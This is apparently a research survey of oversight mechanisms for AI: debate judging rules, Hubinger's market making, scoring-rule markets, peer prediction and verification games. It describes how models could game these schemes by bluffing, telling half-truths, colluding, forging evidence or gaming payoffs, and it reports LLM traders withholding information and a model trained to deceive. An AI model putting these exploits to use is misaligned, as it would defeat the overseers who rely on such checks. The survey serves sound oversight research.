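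It is hard to specify which set of questions the share ε should be measured over. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions might be wrong about most of the questions in a debate, because trained players could steer towards that 1%. Conversely, a reader pointed out that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so the challenger could use its allowance to overrule every answer that matters to the debate. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then reduce it slightly, but this bases ε on what keeps the system useful rather than on what is safe.

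Judging errors can also cause disproportionately many mistakes during learning. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, wrong feedback in k rounds adds roughly k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which the best learner makes M mistakes with a perfect judge, but k misjudged rounds force mistakes proportional to M × k. These problems are worst cases, and the result holds even when the two players cooperate.

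## Choosing a winner by the evidence each side can produce

In the random-check game, the judge may be wrong about the one claim it examines. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) instead considers a judge who can check any piece of evidence reliably but only has time to check a few. The judge first announces a rule that gives each player's chance of winning for every possible pair of submissions. Two players who know the facts then submit evidence at the same time. Each player only wants to win, and the facts limit what it can submit.

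In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases went with rising or falling productivity. Of the 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists argue for opposite sides, and each must present four supporting cases. The politician checks every case presented, and an economist who presents a false one loses at once.

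Both economists can find four true cases, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do it. But the economist with 32 cases has more to choose from, and the politician can reward that. Heckett and Conitzer suggest favouring cases from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages. But if each case has a 10% chance of coming from such a country, an economist with 32 cases has a 97% chance of having at least one, compared with 57% for an economist with 8. Kovařík and Carey asked how often the most persuasive answer is right, whereas here the judge decides beforehand what will count as persuasive.

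A smaller example in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows how an arbitrary rule helps. Each of five facts supports a speaker with probability one half, and the listener wants to agree if at least three do. The speaker can present only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible situations, those in which the speaker has exactly two. A better rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with at least three supporting facts always has such a pair, while a speaker with exactly two has one in only 4 of the 10 situations. The listener is then wrong in 4 of the 32 situations, and no other rule makes fewer errors.

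### Ranking every possible submission

Heckett and Conitzer's simplest general rule is a random ranking. The judge publishes a randomly ordered list of every submission that either player might make, and the player whose submission ranks higher wins. Each player has a dominant strategy of submitting its highest-ranked option, so neither needs to know the other's evidence.

If the right side has m options and the wrong side has n, each of the m + n options is equally likely to rank highest, so the wrong side wins with probability n/(m + n). The figures below apply this formula to the minimum wage example, a calculation Heckett and Conitzer don't make.

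| Cases each economist presents | Right side's possible sets | Wrong side's possible sets | Wrong side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 8/40 = 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 70/(35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2% |

The improvement comes from ranking whole sets of cases. If the judge ranked single cases and compared only each economist's best one, the wrong side would still win 20% of the time, however many cases the economists presented.

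A judge who knew that the split was 32 to 8 could ask one economist for nine cases, which only the right side could produce. The ranking rule doesn't require the judge to know the numbers. The idea behind it predates AI debate. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker may show one of several equally informative signals. The best rule is to put the signals in order and treat showing the fifth as an admission that the first four are unfavourable.

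### Highlighting a few submissions

If the players know each other's evidence, the judge can use a more accurate rule:

1. The judge highlights a small random share of each side's possible submissions.
2. For every pair of highlighted submissions, one from each side, the judge tosses a coin to decide which would win, and publishes the results.
3. In the debate, a highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted. If neither player submits a highlighted one, each has an even chance.

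In the minimum wage example, the judge highlights about 0.45% of all sets of four. On average, the right side has 162 highlighted sets and the wrong side has 0.3. The wrong side has none 73% of the time. If it has three, each of the right side's sets has a one in eight chance of beating all three, and the chance that none of the 162 does is less than one in a billion.

| | Ranking | Highlighting |
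|---|---|---|
| Must players know each other's evidence? | No | Yes |
| Wrong side's chance in the example | 0.2% | At most 0.0035% |
| Error as the ratio m/n grows | Falls roughly in proportion to n/m | Eventually falls faster than any power of n/m |

The 0.0035% is Heckett and Conitzer's upper limit, and it is a loose one. Working out the underlying formula directly gives about 0.00002%.

The highlighting rule works badly if the players can't see each other's evidence. The right side doesn't know which of its highlighted sets to submit, so whenever the wrong side also has a highlighted set, the result is close to a coin toss. In the example, the wrong side would win about 14% of the time, far more often than under the ranking rule. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game with hidden evidence in which the wrong side wins with probability at least n/(2m) under any rule. So no general guarantee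 for such games can be more than twice as good as the ranking rule's.

When evidence is hidden, having more of it can hurt the right side. Suppose the wrong side can submit only one of rock, paper and scissors, and the right side can submit only the one that beats it. A judge who follows the usual rules of the game never picks the wrong winner. If the right side can instead submit any of the three, it can no longer infer from its own options what the opponent has. The wrong side then wins at least one time in six, whatever rule the judge uses.

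Both random rules leave some chance of error, and finding out whether an error-free rule exists can be very hard. Given a list of the possible situations and a proposed rule, a computer can quickly calculate how often the wrong side wins. But Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, with conditions such as "A is true or B is false", into a debate that has an error-free rule exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This result doesn't limit the two random rules, which a judge can create without searching.

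### When players can forge evidence

Suppose the economist with 8 cases can also forge cases, and the judge catches each forgery 80% of the time. The politician recognises 200 historical periods, so the economist can combine three true cases with a forged one from any of the other 192. This gives the economist 10,752 possible sets, compared with 70 using only true cases. The best of these sets outranks the honest opponent's best 23% of the time, and the judge misses the forgery 20% of the time, so the economist wins 4.6% of debates instead of 0.2%. If the judge catches only half of all forgeries, the economist's best strategy is to forge two cases, which wins 23% of debates.

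Immediate defeat does not deter forgery here, because the economist was almost certain to lose anyway. In the 80% case, an additional penalty worth 6% of the prize would make forgery unprofitable.

Forgery can also be hard to detect. The competitive debaters that Chen and colleagues observed invented evidence and also misread the task's requirements in their own favour. A word-for-word check of quotations would not expose these misreadings.

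Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, similarly assume that an AI system can hide its abilities but not fake them. The assumption is more plausible for abilities than for historical claims, since a model can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond it.

### When one fact counts many times

Both rules measure how many submissions a player has, which is useful only if the right side has more. A player can raise this number without finding more evidence. For instance, the economist with 8 cases could split one national increase into 26 regional ones and have 33, all of which would pass the judge's check. Heckett and Conitzer don't discuss this exploit, but their formula for the ranking rule shows how much a player would gain from it.

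| Right side's cases | Wrong side's cases | Wrong side wins, one case each | Wrong side wins, sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 22 | 18 | 45% | 29% |
| 32 | 33 (one case split into 26) | 51% | 53% |
| 32 | 40 (every case split into five) | 56% | 72% |
| 8 | 32 | 80% | 99.8% |

If the correct side splits its cases too, the result depends on which side splits them more finely. The politician can prevent this by fixing the list of historical periods in advance, as in the original example. Free-form arguments have no such list, and a language model can reword one argument thousands of times. A judge that ranked each exact wording would reward the player with more computing power.

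The problem in the last row of the table can arise without either side using a trick. Eight careful studies may outweigh 32 poor ones, and a rule that counts all studies equally then favours the wrong side. Asking for sets of four makes this worse because it magnifies either side's advantage in numbers. The damage is limited if such cases are rare. In Heckett and Conitzer's theorem about highlighting, a 1% share of exceptions adds at most one percentage point to the limit on the error.

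### When the judge can change the rule afterwards

The players must also believe that the judge will apply the announced rule. If they expect the judge to ignore the ranking, they have no reason to submit their highest-ranked cases. The judge then can't tell from the ranks who has more evidence and is right to ignore them, so the wrong side wins half the time by presenting four true cases. If the players expect the judge to follow the ranking, a high rank suggests that a player had many cases to choose from, so the judge has a reason to follow the ranking.

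Economists have studied when a judge needs to make a binding promise to follow a decision rule. For one speaker and a yes-or-no decision, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) proved that the judge has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the speaker, provided the number of possible situations is finite. Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman showed in *Mechanisms with Evidence* (2019) that a binding promise is also unnecessary in a class of problems where several players hold evidence.

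Commitment can matter when the judge has more than two options. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example, retold here as a story about grants. A foundation has applicants of two kinds: 40% deserve a full grant and 60% deserve half. Those who deserve half have a document that shows this, but they can hide the document. The foundation scores 1 for a correct grant, −1 for a grant of the wrong size and 0 for a refusal. Its best rule without lotteries is to give half to anyone who shows the document and nothing to anyone else, which scores 0.6 on average.

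Once the applications are in, however, the foundation knows that everyone without a document deserves a full grant, so it wants to pay them one. If applicants expect that, they will all hide their documents. The foundation then does best to give everyone half, which scores only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a general condition under which this problem doesn't arise. If players have a finite number of strategies, commitment adds nothing as long as slight changes to the best rule only slightly change the result the judge can achieve.

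A debate with a single winner has only two outcomes, but a judge who awards graded scores has many more to choose from and may again be tempted to revise the rule. A person or language model that reads the evidence might favor the more striking case, while a program that compares ranks applies the rule as written.

Debates of several rounds restrict the judge in a different way. Heckett and Conitzer treat such a debate as a single choice between complete plans for how to respond. But the judge sees only the moves the players make, so it can't reward one plan over another for a reply the opponent never prompted. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds hold under this restriction.

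### Checking one claim instead of eight cases

The judge in the minimum wage example checks eight cases because each economist has to prove everything they submit. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein mention an alternative for their setting with five facts. The first player names three facts and claims, without proof, that they support its side. The second player wins only by showing that one of the three supports the other side. This debate never produces the wrong winner, and the judge checks a single fact.

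The politician could do the same by asking one economist to list 20 supporting cases and letting the other pick one to check. An economist with 32 cases can list 20 true ones, but an economist with only 8 must include at least 12 false ones. An opponent who knows the cases will pick a false one, and even an opponent who picked at random would do so at least 60% of the time.

This game again has a proposer and a challenger, and its guarantee depends on the challenger being able to find a false claim. Under the ranking rule, a player only has to find evidence for its own side.

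## Paying arguers for changing a forecast

Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* (2020) needs only one arguer, which takes whichever side pays at the moment. It involves two models and a human judge. One model, the forecaster, predicts what the judge will finally believe. The other, the arguer, earns its payoff by changing that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, a training run goes as follows:

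1. The forecaster reads the question and any arguments so far, and states the probability it expects the judge to give "yes" at the end.
2. The arguer sees this forecast and writes the argument that will move it furthest, in either direction.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a probability.

Training rewards the forecaster for coming close to the judge's final probability, and the arguer for how much each argument changes the forecast. If one argument would move the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 and another from 0.6 to 0.1, the arguer picks the second, which earns 0.5 instead of 0.3. After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the arguer.

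The name "market making" comes from financial markets, where a market maker posts a price at which anyone can trade. Hubinger imagines a trader who can also influence the event. If a share that pays $1 for "yes" costs $0.60 and the trader can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.9, each dollar spent returns $1.50 on average. If the price doesn't move even with such a trader in the market, it must already reflect everything the trader could do.

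### The forecast that no argument can move

In the intended equilibrium, the forecaster immediately states what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. No argument would then change the forecast, so the arguer earns nothing.

Hubinger gives two main reasons for preferring market making to debate. A debate presents the best arguments for two answers, while market making allows any argument that would change the judge's mind. Market making also rewards each argument separately, so developers can train the arguer to be myopic, caring only about its next reward, whereas a debater has to plan until the end of the debate. Hubinger expects it to be easier to check that a model does no long-term planning at all than that its planning stops when the debate ends.

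A commenter objected that market making is less efficient than debate. In the prime-counting debate, the judge could rely on subtotals because an opponent would attack a false one. In market making, the arguer has no opponent, so a judge who can add only two numbers at a time must follow the whole sum. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own answers for each half of the list. When the models trained on the shorter lists, an arguer would be rewarded for exposing any error in those answers.

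This works as long as each question depends on smaller ones. Otherwise, the commenter pointed out, errors can support each other in a circle. The forecaster's belief that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify 8 − 5 = 2, which would justify 2 + 5 = 8.

### Persuading without informing

A forecaster that accurately predicts the judge will reproduce the judge's mistakes. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may stay more convincing than any true one, even after the judge has heard every counterargument. Another commenter imagined an opening argument that convinces the judge and persuades the judge to stop reading. The forecast would then stop changing, and the process would end as if it had succeeded.

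An arguer can also mislead with true statements. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance. A striking fact raises the estimate to 40%, but the fact and its context together raise it only to 20%. An arguer paid by how far the estimate moves earns 0.3 for stating the fact alone and 0.1 for giving the context too.

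Market making partly corrects this, because the arguer can earn another 0.2 by supplying the context in the next step. A forecaster that has learned to expect the correction will go straight to 20%, and the half-truth then earns no more than the whole truth. But the correction may never come if the arguer doesn't know the context. As a remedy, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting buyers of information obtain further information about each item before paying for it. They consider their version for training AI models still imperfect.

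To counter outright lies, Hubinger proposes attaching a copy of the arguer to each argument, so that a later argument can include questions to the copy that expose the lie. If the lie moved the forecast a long way, exposing it should move the forecast back and earn just as large a reward.

An arguer that plans ahead can also exploit payment for movement by pushing the forecast back and forth. If it has several arguments for each side, it could alternate them to move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and back, earning 0.2 for each move. Ten moves would earn 2.0, more than any single argument could. Hubinger relies on two safeguards. A myopic arguer doesn't plan a series of moves, and a well-trained forecaster doesn't react to an argument if it expects a later one to cancel it.

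The commenter who raised the efficiency objection doubted that training would reach this point. In his example, the question is how many coins in a large set landed heads. The judge can look at one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the arguer reveals shifts the judge's estimate by half a head. If the forecaster always states the right total, the arguer earns nothing. But if the arguer reveals random coins on some turns and stays silent on others, the forecaster can't predict the judge's final estimate exactly, and each revealed coin earns a payoff.

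Hubinger answered that this arguer isn't myopic in his sense, because it considers how its own habits affect the forecaster's earlier predictions. He proposed extra checks during training to enforce this stricter myopia, but said nobody knew whether they would work.

### Paying only for improvement

A market scoring rule pays for moving a forecast towards the truth and charges for moving it away. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), introduced these rules so that a market could work even with very few traders. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives its own score minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, the payoff is

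b · ln(p_new / p_old)

where b sets the stakes and the p's are the probabilities that the new and old forecasts gave to the actual outcome. With b = 1, moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 earns ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 if the claim is true and ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 if it is false. The move is profitable on average only for a forecaster who thinks the claim is more than 77% likely. One who believes 75% earns 0.05 on average by reporting 75%, but loses 0.04 by reporting 90%.

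| Change of forecast | Payoff if the claim is true | Payoff if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster, 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.18 | −0.22 |
| Second forecaster, 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.41 | −1.39 |
| Third forecaster, 0.9 to 0.8 | −0.12 | +0.69 |
| Total | +0.47 | −0.92 |

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each forecaster as, in effect, paying the previous forecaster's score. The middle forecasts' scores cancel out, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. A sponsor who opens a yes-or-no market at 0.5 can therefore lose at most b · ln 2, or about 0.69b.

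A forecaster can profit under this rule by misleading others, even though moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and back earns zero. Suppose it knows that a claim is true and the forecast stands at 0.5. An honest move to 0.9 earns 0.59. If it instead lowers the forecast to 0.3, it loses 0.51. When the next forecaster takes this as evidence and lowers the forecast further to 0.1, the first one raises it to 0.9 and earns 2.20. Its total is 1.69, and the forecaster it misled loses 1.10. If nobody else moves the forecast after the bluff, the first forecaster can still raise it to 0.9 and earn 0.59 in total, so bluffing leaves it worse off only if someone else corrects the forecast first.

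The rule rewards honesty only for forecasters who ignore their later payoffs, as *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) states. One remedy is to let each forecaster report only once, which makes reports truthful if forecasters believe the others are rational, according to *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020). *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) instead changes the payments, which removes the incentive to delay or misreport but increases the sponsor's worst-case loss.

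A forecast alone doesn't show the judge why it changed. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) also rewards evidence, by lowering b as good evidence accumulates. If a forecaster's evidence lowers b from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the forecast at 0.5, the forecaster earns 0.07 whatever the outcome. At a forecast of 0.9, similar evidence earns only 0.03 on average, so evidence earns the most when the forecast is near 0.5. In market making, by contrast, evidence that leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing.

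### When nobody learns the truth

Market scoring rules need an outcome, and argument games often address questions whose answers nobody can check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last participant's forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and report once. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and each earlier one gets

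r · ln(q_new / q_old) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q_new) / (1 − q_old))

where r is the final forecast and the q's are the new and old probabilities of "yes". Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.23 if the final forecast is 0.9, earns 0.05 if it is 0.8, and loses 0.31 if it is 0.6.

Paying a forecaster by comparison with just one other person would create two temptations. The first is to sound too certain, which can earn the forecaster more if the other person sees the report. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5, the forecaster believes 0.6, and the other person knows nothing and repeats the forecaster's report. Reporting 0.6 then earns 0.02, while reporting 0.99 earns 0.64.

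If the other person doesn't see the report, the forecaster earns more by hedging. Suppose both start at 50% and each privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. A forecaster whose hint is "yes" now believes 70%. But the other person may have received the opposite hint, so the forecaster expects that person's forecast to average only 53%. It therefore earns the most by reporting 53%.

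Srinivasan and colleagues reduce both temptations by placing at least k other forecasters, each with new information, between a report and the forecast that settles it. The final forecaster then knows so much that one false report hardly matters. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these conditions:

- All forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about their average payoff.
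- Each possible piece of private information leads to a different probability.
- Once the truth is given, one forecaster's information says nothing more about another's.
- No one's information is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

In the example with hints that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives k = 6. If two possible hints differ only slightly in what they imply, a forecaster can more easily pass one off as the other. Cutting that difference to a tenth of its size, with everything else unchanged, raises k to 59.

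The independence condition is doubtful for language models, which often learn from the same text. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each move to 80%. Their combined forecast should be 94% if their evidence is independent, but only 80% if they read the same article. It is impossible to tell which case applies from the forecasts alone. *Tell Me Why* (2025) proposes paying forecasters for explanations according to the information the explanations add.

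Forecasters can also agree on a report that has nothing to do with their evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues note that if everyone makes the same report, nobody improves on anyone else's and the payoff is zero, less than under honest reporting. But the first forecaster is still paid if the agreed report differs from the market's opening forecast. If the market opens at 0.5 and everyone reports 0.99, the first forecaster earns 0.64. An honest group that ends at 0.8 earns 0.19 in total, so a group that shares its earnings would do better by agreeing on 0.99. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout is another equilibrium, although Srinivasan and colleagues consider it implausible.

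The most direct remedy proposed is to put k trusted forecasters at the end of the sequence. The forecaster just before them expects the final forecast to be honest, so that forecaster reports honestly too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone earlier. However, developers must find trusted forecasters who have independent information about the question.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of self-resolving markets, which settle on their own final price, and calls them a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid the traders according to final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the actual results, so the market isn't evidence for self-resolving markets.

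### Influencing the settlement

A forecaster who can affect the outcome has another way to profit. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies two players who trade under a market scoring rule and then take part in the vote that settles the market. A legislator who moves the forecast for a bill from 0.5 to 0.99 earns 0.68 if the bill passes and loses 3.91 if it fails, and so has a strong reason to vote for it. When a judge's verdict settles the market, a model that can persuade the judge has the same incentive to bring about the outcome it bet on.

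Hossain and colleagues face this problem because their market can settle a question using the evidence that traders submit. After K items have arrived, the market draws an answer at random, favouring the one with more support. A "temperature" τ sets how random the draw is. On a yes-or-no question, a trader who withholds some of their m items can change the probability of either answer by at most m/(2τK). If the trader holds 10 of 100 items and τ = 1, the limit is 5 percentage points.

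But at that temperature, an answer supported by 80% of the evidence beats one supported by 20% in only 65% of draws. Setting τ to 0.1 raises this to 99.8%, but it also raises the limit on the trader's influence to 50 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues point out that a sponsor can use the random draw only for payments and read the answer directly from the evidence.

Another reply is to keep a more reliable but costly way of finding the truth in reserve. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) mentions a mechanism by Moroz for cases where outsiders may bribe forecasters. Participants can challenge the result and trigger the more reliable method.

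Language models could also settle disputes. On the prediction market Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), two models given only information from before the final vote agreed with its result in about 89% of cases. The models and voters could still both be wrong when they agree, and a trader might be able to mislead the models.

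### Tests with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), the first implementation of market making, ran the exchange between the models without the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, also without training, on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. In each exchange, the same model served as both forecaster and arguer. The exchange stopped after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other.

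The final forecast was often more accurate than the first. Qwen 8B's accuracy rose by 11 to 18 percentage points on every question set, and Llama 70B's rose by 17 on questions about common misconceptions. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including four of the five sets for each of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The stopping rule is also loose, since forecasts that move from 0.42 to 0.50 to 0.58 count as settled even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes".

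Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than with debate. But their forecaster judged each question itself instead of predicting a separate judge's final belief, and no model learned from a payoff. The experiment therefore shows that criticism can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't test Hubinger's equilibrium. The researchers left the study of deceptive arguers for later work.

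In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three language models traded under a market scoring rule. Each had private information, and their combined information determined the answer. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability close to 1. That probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5 in the hardest, where traders had to reason about what others knew about each other. More capable models, tested in April 2026, did better in all but the hardest version. In that version, they were confidently wrong less often, but their forecasts stayed near 0.5.

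The traders did withhold information. In 99% of markets, their public comments were on average much shorter than their private notes. They timed their deception poorly, though. Even when the market ran for nine rounds, they revealed more in rounds 3 and 6, as if it were about to end. Galanis concludes that they could not plan over several rounds, as a profitable bluff requires. But none of them had been trained on these payoffs, and training might teach them to bluff.

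In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model that was rewarded when its answer helped predict another model's answer. In their method, called peer prediction, several models answer the same question. A small model estimates how likely one answer is, first without seeing a second answer and then after seeing it. The model that wrote the second answer receives the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. For example, if its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, it receives ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The idea is that a true and informative answer helps predict what others will say.

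The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any correct answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on these scores also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

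Only one of the four models supplying answers was instructed to deceive, so the honest models usually had other honest answers to predict. Models that shared a lie could predict one another's answers just as well, and Qiu and colleagues leave such collusion as an open problem.

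## Deposits and bounties in disputes over computations

When the answer is the output of a computer program, a judge can catch a lie by running the program again, even if all the players tell the same lie, but the program may take far too long to rerun. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) studied a client who gives such a program to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. They called this refereed delegation.

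In the version that most later systems use, the judge looks for the first step at which the players' records disagree. There must be one, because the players agree on the program's starting state but not on its result. The judge finds it by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. If the players agree on the state halfway through, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. A program with a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds, after which the judge runs the one disputed step and sees who is wrong. Each player commits to its states by posting hashes, short fingerprints that are practically impossible to reproduce from different data. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype that worked for ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

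As in doubly-efficient debate, obfuscation fails here because the challenger can repeat the computation.

Canetti and colleagues assumed that one server would be honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to check for free, and designed Truebit, which pays for checking. Truebit runs on Ethereum, a public network whose computers all repeat the same calculations and can therefore handle only small ones. A customer posts a task with a fee. A proposer, chosen by lottery, puts up a deposit and posts a result, and anyone else with a deposit may challenge it before a deadline. If nobody does, the result stands and the proposer collects the fee. Otherwise the proposer and challenger narrow their disagreement to a single step, the Ethereum network checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit. If the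 proposer posts 100 intermediate states per round, narrowing a trillion-step computation to one step takes 6 rounds.

### Disputes over machine learning

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. Two companies train the same model on the same data for a client and return different models. The judge finds the error in two stages:

1. Each company sends hashes of the model at, say, 20 points during training. The judge finds the first hash that differs, and the companies retrain the stretch before it, saving the model more often. They repeat this until a single training step remains.
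2. Each company sends hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge finds the first operation that differs and runs it.

If a company saves 20 checkpoints at each level, it repeats about 5% of the training (1/20 + 1/400 + …). The judge needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method requires two honest companies to get identical results, which graphics processors don't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. With it, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on one data-centre processor and 374% longer on a smaller one. That is still far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof of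 correctness needs, which is at least 10,000 times as much as the program itself. *EigenAI* (2026) instead requires every rerun to use the same type of hardware and the same software, and *TAO* (2025) accepts small differences within a measured tolerance.

If both companies are dishonest, the judge exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay companies for honest training and for exposing errors.

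### Why a bounty alone never removes cheating

Suppose a challenger pays c to check a result and receives a bounty B if it catches a cheat. A proposer that cheats gains g if it goes undetected and loses its deposit D if it is caught. For a model in training, losing the deposit would mean a lower reward. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) analyse a game of this form in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*.

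| | Proposer cheats | Proposer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | Challenger B − c, proposer −D | Challenger −c, proposer 0 |
| Challenger doesn't check | Challenger 0, proposer g | Both 0 |

If the challenger always checks, the proposer does best to be honest. But checking an honest proposer wastes money, and once the challenger stops checking, cheating becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, both players therefore choose at random.

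When the proposer cheats with probability p, checking earns pB − c on average. The challenger is indifferent when

p = c/B

At c = 1 and B = 100, the cheating rate is 1%. If cheating were any rarer, nobody would check. A larger bounty lowers the rate but can't bring it to zero.

When the challenger checks with probability x, cheating earns (1 − x)g − xD. This is no better than honesty if

x ≥ g/(g + D)

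If the gain from cheating is g = 900 and the deposit is D = 100, the challenger has to check at least 90% of the time to deter cheating. TAO combines voluntary challenges with random audits and considers a total checking rate of about 5%. At that rate, the deposit must be at least 19 times the gain from cheating.

In the example, a wrong result gets through 1% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. Raising both the bounty and the deposit to 1,000 cuts cheating to 0.1%, but checking also falls, to 900/1,900 or 47%, because there is less cheating to find. Wrong results then get through about 0.05% of the time. Mamageishvili and Felten also consider challengers who themselves lose L when a cheat succeeds. That lowers the cheating rate to c/(B + L), which is still above zero.

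Adding challengers can increase cheating. If ten challengers split the original bounty of 100 whenever several catch the same cheat, each checks only 21% of the time. The chance that at least one checks stays at 90%, but sharing makes checking less rewarding, so cheating rises from 1% to 2.3%. Designers may still want several challengers in case some go offline.

In the verifier's dilemma, nobody has a reason to check a proposer who is expected to be honest, but without checks the proposer has no reason to be honest. This resembles the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in debate, where honest players forget how to refute lies. The dilemma also affects optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions outside Ethereum and post results that stand unless someone challenges them, usually within a week. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that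 the two largest rollups let anyone check results but typically don't pay for checking as long as every result is correct.

### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected two simpler remedies. Paying people to check doesn't ensure that they do it properly, and paying them for errors they find fails when they expect to find none. Truebit therefore requires the proposer to submit a wrong result in about one task in 1,000, and pays a large prize to whoever catches it.

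If a share e of results contain planted errors and the prize is J, checking pays even when every proposer is otherwise honest, provided that

e · J > c

At e = 1/1,000 and c = 1, the prize must exceed 1,000. Challengers then have a reason to check every result, so a proposer who cheats can expect to lose its deposit. Unlike the bounty, the prize gives challengers a reason to check even when no proposer cheats. Mamageishvili and Felten note that the system's designer could also keep the ordinary bounty and post false claims. In the example, more than 1% of claims would have to be false.

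Challengers must not be able to tell which errors are planted. In Truebit, the proposer first commits to hashes of a right and a wrong result, and a random draw then decides which one it must submit. The draw combines a secret number, which the proposer has already committed to, with data that the Ethereum network produces only afterwards. Only the proposer can see the outcome until the deadline for challenges has passed. If the error was planted, the proposer then reveals the right result, so the customer still gets it.

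Early reviewers found two weaknesses in this scheme. A proposer could publish its secret number early to show that its result contained no planted error, and challengers would then stop looking for real ones. If a proposer does this, the scheme now cancels its results, destroys half of its deposit and gives the other half to whoever reports the leak. A proposer could also commit to two wrong results, since nobody had a reason to check the one it revealed after a planted error. Challengers must now say which of the two results they dispute before they know which one the proposer put forward.

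Planted errors are expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation, partly to attract enough challengers. Mamageishvili and Felten propose also paying challengers when the result is correct. At random times, a challenger must post a reply that it can work out only by doing the computation. If a correct reply pays 100 and checking costs 1, a challenger that has to reply 1% of the time breaks even, ignoring the costs of posting the reply and locking up a deposit.

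### Challenging one's own false claim

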